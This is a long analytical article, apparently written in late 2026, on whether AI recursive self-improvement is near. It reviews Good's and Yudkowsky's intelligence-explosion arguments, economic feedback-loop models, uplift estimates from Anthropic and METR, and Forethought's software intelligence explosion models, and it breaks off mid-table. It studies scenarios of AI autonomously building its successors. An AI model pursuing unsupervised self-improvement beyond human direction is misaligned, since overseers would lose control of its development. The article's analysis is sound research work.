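# Is recursive self-improvement in AI near? The signals and the case for skepticism

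## What recursive self-improvement means, and what "near" could mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build better ones. Some authors reserve the term for a process that runs without people. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it became widely known only in 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, traces the phrase's sudden popularity to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic. That report, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives data on how much of the company's work its Claude models were doing. Executives, investors and journalists now use the term, but not always with the same meaning.

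### Origins of the idea

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

The word "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that outdoes people at everything also outdoes them at designing machines, but its successor might not be much better, and the gains might not hold up from one generation to the next. The argument also needs the premise that, within a certain class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of whatever those systems can design. The philosopher David Chalmers named this the "proportionality thesis". *Intelligence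 Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats it as an open question about returns on investment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spent years popularizing the term "recursive self-improvement". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests he may have coined it. In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of a programmer who asks an AI for a chess program. The AI writes one and remains as it was. If the programmer instead asks for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, the AI may be able to install the result in itself, because it uses such an algorithm. The slightly improved AI then works on the next problem. Yudkowsky expected this process to produce, at some point, an enormous jump in capability within weeks or hours. He did not expect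 this from every self-improving program. A compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) can make itself faster by optimizing its own code, but only once, which he compared to buying a single bond and spending the interest.

The economist Robin Hanson debated this with him at the time and was not persuaded. Hanson (2010), in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, likened minds to cities, which work well because people have got many interdependent details right. Nobody understands a city well enough to redesign it all at once, so cities improve gradually, and Hanson expected the same of minds. He also objected that "recursive" is ambiguous, which is just as true in the 2026 debate. It could mean that growth accelerates, or that several factors encourage one another in a loop, which does not always accelerate.

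### How a company makes a frontier model

In Yudkowsky's example, a program rewrites its own code. Frontier models, the most capable current systems, are made differently. Each is a very large network of numerical weights. Its developer begins with pretraining, in which software repeatedly has the network predict text and adjusts the weights slightly after each attempt. This takes an enormous amount of computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed".

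Post-training makes the base model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process makes the patterns of text that led to success more likely. In coding and mathematics, a program can check the answers automatically. Good conduct is harder to check, and Pachocki says another AI usually grades the model's actions against a written specification. AI systems therefore already help train AI systems.

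Developers seldom know in advance which change to this process will help, so they run experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers design a possible improvement, write evaluations to judge it and infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and integrate the ideas that worked into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others. The work uses three kinds of computing power: training compute produces the released model, experimental compute tests ideas, and inference compute runs existing models, including those that assist the researchers.

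OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents (AI programs that write, run and correct code on their own) using a classification from the research group Epoch AI. The classification divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analyzing the results, and communicating them. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August their output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total.

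When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little context. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two to three days. Futurism's *Creation Myth* recounts that the OpenAI team behind the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex used early versions of it to debug its own training. OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol optimize the low-level programs that run its models on chips, which Turing Post gives as an example of AI improving part of the system it runs on. Such gains make a model cheaper or faster to use and may free computing power for research, but they do not by themselves make the next model smarter.

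Anthropic divides the work more simply, into engineering and research, and finds the same gap in both. Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but remains well behind them at choosing goals.

### Four claims that the debate runs together

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, found usage of "RSI" so inconsistent that they built their analysis on other terms. They define four, paraphrased here:

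| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. |
| R&D automatability | AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. |
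| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. |

It is tempting to read the table as a staircase, on which each step leads to the next. It is not one.

Feedback loops are common. Engineers have long used computers to design computer chips, and Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) points out that AI has played a part in AI design for years. But a feedback loop can have very little effect. In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers working with computers from ten years earlier or ten years ahead. Chip performance was then doubling about every eighteen months, and he guessed that the older computers would lengthen this to nineteen months and the newer ones would shorten it to seventeen. A tool can also be useful without replacing the people who use it.

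If a company replaced a thousand researchers with AI of equal ability at equal cost, its research capacity would not change. The best reason to expect automation to matter a great deal is that software is easy to copy and gets cheaper to run, so the thousand could soon become a million. But a million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, and ideas may get harder to find. Yudkowsky himself described an "intelligence fizzle", in which engineers build machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone and millions of von Neumanns accomplish little more than one. Cunningham and colleagues likewise argue, against Good, that full automation need not bring an explosion if there are diminishing returns or a bottleneck somewhere in the loop. Even where full automation is possible, slow adoption or regulation could keep people in their jobs.

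Self-sustaining acceleration could also come before full automation, because it requires human labor to stay constant, not to fall to zero. A laboratory with a fixed staff would qualify if its tools improved fast enough, even if people still chose every project.

An explosion in the strict sense is a stronger claim still. Yudkowsky illustrated it with imaginary researchers who are themselves software, running on the chips they design. Their first doubling of chip speed takes eighteen months. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes nine months, the third four and a half, and so on. These intervals add up to thirty-six months, at which point the speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky noted that physics rules this out, and that the researchers would stop speeding up if chip technology stalled. In more realistic models too, a feedback loop strong enough to sustain acceleration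 today can weaken as some input runs short. The acceleration would then be temporary, though it could still matter a great deal to people living through it.

### Who means what by "RSI"

Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says "We are not there yet". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (June 4, 2026) uses the same sense, quoting Clark on a future in which each version of Claude could build the next without human involvement.

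Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had announced "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. OpenAI was describing a situation "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI". Anthropic reported that too but did not call it RSI, so the two statements do not show that the companies disagreed about the facts or that OpenAI was ahead. OpenAI's own use of the term is not entirely consistent either. Its September report, *Research acceleration*, refers to "full RSI" as something the company does not yet know how to reach safely, while its job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* uses RSI as the name of a team.

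Startups use RSI as a label for what they hope to build. "AI is code, and AI can code," the entrepreneur Richard Socher said of his new venture, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which soon raised more than $650 million, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026). The same article notes that no AI can yet create a complete, improved copy of itself.

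RSI can also refer to improving the "harness", the software around a model, rather than the model's weights. The newsletter Latent Space describes a widely read post by the AI researcher Lilian Weng as recasting RSI in this way. An agent that rewrites its harness is improving itself more literally than a model that helps a company train a separate successor, but this may or may not lead to a more capable next generation.

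### Is there a "self" in the process?

Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the AI industry's claims, thinks the confusion goes beyond loose usage. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is supposed to be. Every improvement loop needs a signal of what counts as better, and where people no longer supply it, an automated substitute must. Good substitutes exist for tasks with checkable answers, but not every part of the process has one as good. The agents in a large group are also copies with the same training, so they lack the variety that would correct their errors. Salvaggio compares such a closed loop to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker.

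This is fair as a comment on the phrase. Claude does not improve its own weights, but helps Anthropic's staff produce a different model on Anthropic's chips. The formal definitions, however, do not require an AI to modify itself. The formal model by Cunningham and colleagues includes algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Greater efficiency raises capabilities, and more capable AI helps find further gains in efficiency. Whether progress accelerates depends on how strongly each drives the other. The calculation is the same whether the "system" is one model, a series of models or an entire company, as long as the same inputs stay fixed.

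The part of the objection that still holds is an empirical claim about judgment. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which piece of code an AI should improve and that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. If that remains true, people will remain part of the improvement process and may limit its speed, but AI could still speed up their work.

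### Three readings of "near"

The claim that RSI is near can therefore mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

The weakest claim is that AI already speeds up AI research. Testing it means measuring the overall speedup, which is the ratio of a company's actual pace of progress to the pace it would have managed without AI. This speedup is smaller than researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, because progress also depends on compute. The claim would be false if researchers produced several times as much code but better models arrived no sooner. If the claim is true, RSI in OpenAI's broad sense has begun.

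A second reading is that AI could run the research without people within about two years, which from December 2026 means by the end of 2028. This reading concerns ability, so it could be true even if companies chose to keep people in charge. It covers all six phases of the work, including deciding what to pursue. OpenAI's published goals are a useful marker, but meeting them would not necessarily mean that AI could do all this alone. The company says that it has met its target of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes that system as one that could set its own research questions with less human input, which still leaves some, and OpenAI itself speaks of a researcher that works under human supervision. Forecasts also differ in what they cover. Clark's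 estimate of more than 60% by the end of 2028, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports, is for an AI that fully trains its successor. Jeff Clune, another co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, told Schlak that the chance of "self-improving AI" within two years was about 10%. The two men may be estimating different things, so their views may be closer than their figures.

The most demanding reading is that acceleration would continue without growing outside inputs. This is hard to observe directly because AI companies keep adding chips, and a rapidly growing supply can speed up progress even if the feedback loop is weak. Researchers instead have to estimate the strength of each link in the loop. Cunningham and colleagues made rough estimates in September 2026 and concluded that the loops were not yet strong enough for this, though they appeared to be strengthening.

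## When a feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues reached that conclusion with a model that economists had built for ordinary technologies, long before AI could help with research. In this model, whether acceleration sustains itself depends on the size of three numbers. There are rough estimates for two of them, but almost none for the third, which describes how much research effort a more capable AI model adds. Much of the disagreement about RSI is about this third number.

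### Ideas that get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones published the underlying model of innovation in 1995. Applied to AI, it has researchers improving algorithmic efficiency at a rate that depends on how much research labor there is and on how efficient the algorithms already are. Existing efficiency can push either way. Past discoveries may give researchers better tools, or they may have used up the easy ideas. With *L* for research labor, *A* for algorithmic efficiency, and λ and β as constants, economists often write the model as

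improvement per year = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The exponent on *A* is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on whether this elasticity is above or below one. Once efficiency has doubled, researchers must find twice as much improvement each year to keep the same percentage rate of growth. If the elasticity is 0.5, they find only about 1.4 times as much, so the rate falls.

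Suppose that the number of researchers never changes and that efficiency first doubles in twelve months. The model then gives these results:

| Elasticity | Months for each of the first four doublings | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Progress fizzles out |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Self-sustaining acceleration |

The intervals in the last row add up to about 41 months, so an elasticity that stayed at 1.5 forever would produce an explosion in the strict sense. Yudkowsky's imaginary chip designers, who reached infinite speed after 36 months, correspond to an elasticity of 2. But a loop just above the threshold accelerates slowly. At an elasticity of 1.1, efficiency must grow a thousandfold before the doubling time halves.

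Economists have found elasticities well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Technology in those industries kept improving at a steady rate only because companies and governments kept adding researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of software and of AI algorithms also find an elasticity below one when nothing else feeds back into research. So with human researchers alone, AI progress would belong in the first row.

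### Adding AI to the research staff

The next version of the model adds a second loop, between algorithmic efficiency and AI capabilities. Capability depends on efficiency and training compute, and it joins human labor as an input to further improvements. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities at each step, so one low elasticity is enough to make the whole loop weak.

The effects of the two loops add together, so if the direct effect of existing efficiency is 0.5, the loop through AI has to contribute more than 0.5 for growth to accelerate. Progress can therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided that AI adds research effort fast enough to compensate.

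To estimate this, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity called research effort. They assume that discoveries depend only on the total, whoever or whatever supplies it. This is a strong assumption, but it lets them use the historical record of human research to predict what AI research will yield. Subtracting the direct effect from both sides of the condition, and dividing by what is left, then gives

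return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first term, the return to research, is how much growth in efficiency a given growth in research effort can sustain. If effort has to triple every year for efficiency to triple every year, the return is one. The middle term is the proportional increase in research effort that a more capable model brings, and the last is the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms. Training compute stays fixed throughout.

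### The calibration

To calculate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples each year, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The return is then ln 3 divided by ln 3, which is 1.

To measure capability in the other two terms, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Across past models, doubling the training compute has gone with a gain of about 4.5 ECI points, which makes the elasticity with respect to compute about 6.5 in the units they chose. They use the same elasticity for algorithmic efficiency, reasoning that doubling an algorithm's efficiency is equivalent to doubling the compute. They concede that this may not hold exactly,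 because some research suggests that algorithms have improved faster for very large training runs than for small ones.

With a return of 1 and a capability response of 6.5, the middle term must exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

Gaining one ECI point through better algorithms takes about a 15% increase in efficiency. When the return to research is one, researchers then need 15% more effort to keep improving efficiency at the same percentage rate, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth stays steady if the more capable model supplies exactly that much extra effort, and speeds up without any new staff or chips if it supplies more. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if switching models had made its research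 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues instead look at a longer period. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies could not yet show that AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold uplift. Spreading a fourfold rise over 16 points in equal proportional steps gives

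ln 4 / 16 = 1.386 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% per point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, a little over half of what the condition requires. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the uplift would have to be nearly twelvefold.

This calculation uses the uplift figure for Mythos Preview but a gap measured to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the true gap is wider and the result is lower.

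### The same sum with other uplift figures

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They use it because the loop stays below the threshold even with a number that high. The table below shows the same calculation for other estimates, with the gap held at 16 points. If later models have widened the gap, every result is too high.

| Measure | Factor | Extra effort per ECI point | Loop strength |
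|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person per day at Anthropic | 8 | 13% | 0.84 |
| Staff survey at Anthropic | 4 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Kwa's lower bound on researcher uplift | 2 | 4% | 0.28 |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic, AI's part | 1.8 | 4% | 0.24 |
| Redwood Research's reading of informed staff opinion | 1.5 | 3% | 0.16 |

The first row is an upper extreme. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Even if every added line of code represented added research, the loop would not sustain itself. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that eight times as much code must still mean a more than twofold uplift if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. Some of his colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives the lowest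 figure, suggesting that well-informed employees would put their own speedup closer to 1.5x than 4x.

The 1.8 is the most recent figure and a different kind of measurement, an overall speedup that already reflects any limits compute imposes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The loop-strength calculation assumes that the pace of progress rises in proportion to research effort. If extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and doubling effort raises the pace by only about 40%, then effort must have more than tripled and the loop strength is 0.48 instead of 0.24.

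The pace of research can therefore double even if the loop cannot sustain itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. With outside inputs fixed, acceleration compounds only if each further gain in capability raises the pace by more than the growing scarcity of ideas lowers it. One measurement of the current pace cannot show whether that will happen.

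### Why self-reported uplift overstates the loop

One reason is that people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that it had found in earlier research that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

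Speed can also increase more than the value of the work. A researcher with a coding agent may finish five analyses in the time that one used to take, but perhaps only the first was worth doing. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. Cunningham and colleagues put the self-reported gains from that survey at 1.4 to 2 times, well under the figure from Anthropic's staff.

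The largest correction would be needed even if every answer were accurate, because researchers' labor is only one part of research effort. Under the model's assumptions, each input's weight equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. A fourfold increase in labor then multiplies total effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6. That comes to 3% per ECI point and a loop strength of 0.19, a third of the original result. This correction is approximate. Effort rises by more than 1.6 times if AI labor can easily replace experiments, and by less if every idea needs a large experiment.

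The estimate of the return to research is no more certain, and it may be too low. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when post-training is included. Using this instead of the threefold figure roughly doubles the return, to 2.1, and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point. The staff survey's 9% would then be enough, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. With the 1.8-fold speedup, the loop's strength would be about 0.5, which is still too weak to sustain itself.

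However, research effort may also have grown faster, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. Companies do not publish what they spend on this, so Cunningham and colleagues left it out. On these numbers, their conclusion that the loop is too weak to sustain itself is the more likely one, but it depends on both the uplift and the rate of algorithmic progress being modest.

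### Naam's estimate: five to ten times too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, draws a more confident conclusion from the same model. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". In the terms used above, his estimate puts the loop's current strength between 0.1 and 0.2.

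He argues more broadly that impressive AI statistics bring sharply diminishing returns. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, he writes, and may require better AI. This fits the Jones model. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company could make its researchers much more productive and see no acceleration, because the gain would only offset the growing difficulty.

Other calculations also give a loop strength within Naam's range. The fourfold survey figure, corrected for labor's share of spending, gives 0.19, and the 1.5-fold estimate gives 0.16. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that needs no survey. A company can increase its AI labor by running more copies of a model or by using a better one. Older studies suggest that a gain of one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. Multiplying this by the share of research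 spending that goes to running AI gives the extra effort per point. Nobody outside the companies knows that share, but if it were a tenth, effort would rise by 1.5% to 3% per point, and the loop strength would be 0.1 to 0.2, the same as Naam's range.

The estimate is therefore reasonable for a company that still spends most of its research budget on people and experiments, but much less informative about one that has handed most of the work to AI, because the share of spending could rise quickly. Naam says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, called it in his introduction a cogent case that "necessarily rests on a lot of assumptions".

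Naam also says that progress shows no signs of acceleration, but this depends on the scale used to measure it. ECI rises with the logarithm of compute, so a straight line of ECI scores over time already means that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) is growing exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of ECI, which turns the same scores into a steep curve. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether the loop reaches the threshold, because changing the units raises one elasticity and lowers another by the same factor, leaving the loop equally strong. The relevant sign would be a line of ECI scores that steepens by more than the growth in staff and chips can explain.

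Whether the line is steepening depends on the curve an analyst fits. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the change at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. A change of 1.1 times would mean the line has barely steepened, while 2.9 would mean Naam's claim was out of date within six weeks of publication.

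A second essay by Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), examines time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a benchmark score as a measure of research ability. The effect on the feedback loop depends on whether the gap is widening. An elasticity compares proportional changes, so a constant gap would not change the calculation. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that each ECI point adds less real research than the one before.

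He also replies there to critics who say ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with usable data, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. The point about Anthropic matters most here because Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's models and survey for their calibration.

### Models that make an explosion more plausible

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a later stage of automation, in which AI systems handle the entire development cycle, from formulating research questions to testing and refining new models. They argue that better software might be enough for a runaway process, even on existing chips. This is their answer to skeptics, who have often objected that AI could not build better chips fast enough.

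When AI does all the research, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so research effort grows at least as fast as efficiency. The last two terms of the condition then multiply to one or more, and the outcome depends only on the return to research, which this literature calls *r*. The loop runs away if *r* is greater than one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The ranges fall on both sides of one, with very large uncertainty.

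The numbers from Cunningham and colleagues give a similar result. If the share of research spending that goes to running AI rises from 10% to 100%, effort grows by 15% to 30% per ECI point, and the loop strength becomes roughly 1 to 2. Naam can therefore start from estimates similar to those of Eth and Davidson at Forethought and still disagree with them about RSI, because Naam calculates the strength of the loop today, while they ask what it would be after AI has replaced the researchers.

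The need for compute to run experiments is the main obstacle between those two situations. If experiments still took half of the budget after AI had replaced every researcher, the loop strength would be only about 0.5 to 1. Whether full automation leads to acceleration may therefore depend on how much AI can reduce this need by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones.

If *r* passed the threshold, the size of the acceleration would also be uncertain. Davidson and Thomas Houlden examined this later in 2025, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The size depends on how far *r* exceeds one and how much software can improve before it reaches some limit.

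In April 2026 Davidson, Houlden, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek published a more general theory through the National Bureau of Economic Research. Cunningham and colleagues use it when several things accumulate at once: algorithms, data, and compute for training, experiments and inference. Each can feed the others, so the elasticities can't simply be multiplied along a single chain. The theory instead arranges them all in a matrix. The test is whether the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly the whole system reinforces itself, is greater than one.

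In an invented example with only algorithms and chips, each has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to itself and 0.6 with respect to the other. Either would fizzle out alone, but the dominant eigenvalue is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the pair accelerates.

Extra loops of this kind can only make an explosion more likely, so it looks more plausible in the broader theory than in a calculation limited to software. In the most important loop, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Including this loop changes the question, because the earlier condition holds compute fixed, while this one counts compute bought with AI's earnings as part of the process. Two people could therefore agree on every elasticity and still disagree about whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, if only one of them counts that compute.

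### Elasticities that do not stay constant

All these calculations either treat the elasticities as constant or estimate them from a past period. Cunningham and colleagues think research effort is probably becoming more responsive to capability. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither of those early models was much use to them.

An average can hide such a change. Suppose the fourfold uplift was real, but the first doubling came over 12 ECI points and the second over the last 4. The average would still be 9% per point, but the early rate would be 6% and the current rate 17%, which is above the threshold. Anyone using the average would conclude that the loop was too weak to sustain itself after it had become strong enough. These numbers are invented, but the published data don't rule out such a pattern.

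Elasticities can also fall. AI will probably improve some parts of model training much faster than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt" that stalls. Suppose two training steps each use half of the compute. If AI makes one step ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. If AI makes that step a hundred times as efficient, the overall gain is still only about twofold, because the other step now uses nearly all the compute. Some algorithms also have inherent limits. A low-level program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed.

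AI is likely to improve fastest at tasks with checkable answers, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues call the skills used to improve algorithms "narrow capabilities" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad capabilities". Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to run. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate while most economically valuable skills kept improving at their previous pace, perhaps because they depend on data that faster algorithms cannot supply. A breakthrough in narrow capabilities, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, might later improve the broad ones too.

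Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who helped write the paper, describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a note for METR (2026), published in July with an earlier version of the paper. They considered bottlenecks in data, compute and experiments, and the possibility that only narrow skills would accelerate. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

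The time it takes to produce each generation of AI may also limit growth. The philosopher Toby Ord points to this delay in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he argues that growth to infinity in finite time is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. The equations above assume that every improvement feeds back at once, but in practice much of it has to wait until a company has trained the next model. If that wait has a minimum length, even a very strong loop can complete only a limited number of generations a year, and capabilities stay finite however large each step becomes.

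## AI-written code and researchers' productivity

The main thing missing from the feedback-loop calculation is a measurement of how much research effort a more capable model adds. In public debate, people usually rely instead on how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes and how much code each engineer now produces. Code is easy to count, but most of the dispute is about how much research a given amount of code represents.

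### What Anthropic has counted

In its June report, Anthropic stated that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put the figure at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged into production. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its method for tracing authorship misses some of Claude's lines, and the code not credited to Claude includes code that other software generated automatically.

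According to the same report, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed about the same from 2021 through 2024. It began to climb in 2025 and reached eight times that level in the second quarter of 2026.

Both figures then rose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 for a planned sale of shares, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September. An amended version, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), reports that the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times as high in the three months to September 30 as in 2024.

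| Period | Code per person, as a multiple of the baseline | Baseline | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | 2021–2024 | Merged lines |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 2021–2024 | Merged lines |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2021–2024 | Merged lines |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 | 2024 | Code "contributed" |

Neither the change of baseline nor the earlier trend explains the jump from 8 to 45. Output was flat through 2024, so the 2024 and 2021–2024 baselines are almost the same. If output had kept growing at its average rate over the previous two quarters, it would have reached only about 14 times the baseline.

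Either Anthropic's engineers began producing far more code over the summer, or the two documents measure different things. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the prospectus never defines a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't report how much generated code reaches production without human edits. The denominators may differ too, since the June chart divides by "active contributors", meaning anyone who authored code in the previous twelve months, while the prospectus divides by engineers. If salespeople who occasionally write a script count in the first group but not in the second, the second measure will be higher.

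Simple arithmetic suggests that these figures need careful interpretation. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of a 45-fold total, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times everything an engineer contributed in 2024. Anthropic's engineers are surely not writing 4.5 times as much code by hand, since the prospectus describes them as increasingly directing and reviewing Claude's work. Claude's share must therefore be well above 90%, or the remainder must include much other machine-generated code.

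The share of code written by Claude is less informative than the volume of code, which at least measures output. If engineers dictated every line to an AI as fast as they used to type, the share would be 100% but productivity would not have changed.

### From lines of code to research output

Kwa worked out what the eightfold figure implies in a note that METR published in July. He estimates serial researcher uplift: an uplift of two means that AI is as useful as making every researcher twice as fast at everything. His simplest model, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, treats research as the product of two inputs:

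research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of researchers' time spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median value that people he asked found reasonable. If AI multiplies code output by eight but doesn't speed up thinking, writing or running experiments, research output rises to 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its previous level.

The Cobb-Douglas model fixes in advance how well code can replace other work, so Kwa also tries a more general version with an extra constant, σ, the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below one, code and other work are complements, like left and right shoes, and extra code is of little use without more of the other work. When σ is above one, they are substitutes, like butter and margarine. The Cobb-Douglas model is the case where σ equals one.

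Let *M* be the increase in code, *g* the speedup for each hour of coding, and *U* the uplift. If researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, then with β at one half

*U* = [½*g*^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

Anthropic reported *M*, so the two equations give *g* and *U* for any σ. If σ is 2, for example, the first equation becomes *U* = (*g* + 1)/2. An eightfold rise in code then means that each hour of coding is 4.8 times as productive and the uplift is 2.9.

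### Why the estimate holds at eight times but not at 45

The table below gives the solutions for both of Anthropic's figures. Kwa published those for eight, and the same equations give those for 45.

| σ | Uplift at 8 times the code | Share of time spent coding | Uplift at 45 times the code | Share of time spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2.7 | 17% | 3.7 | 4% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 50% | 6.7 | 50% |
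| 2 (substitutes) | 2.9 | 83% | 12.2 | 96% |

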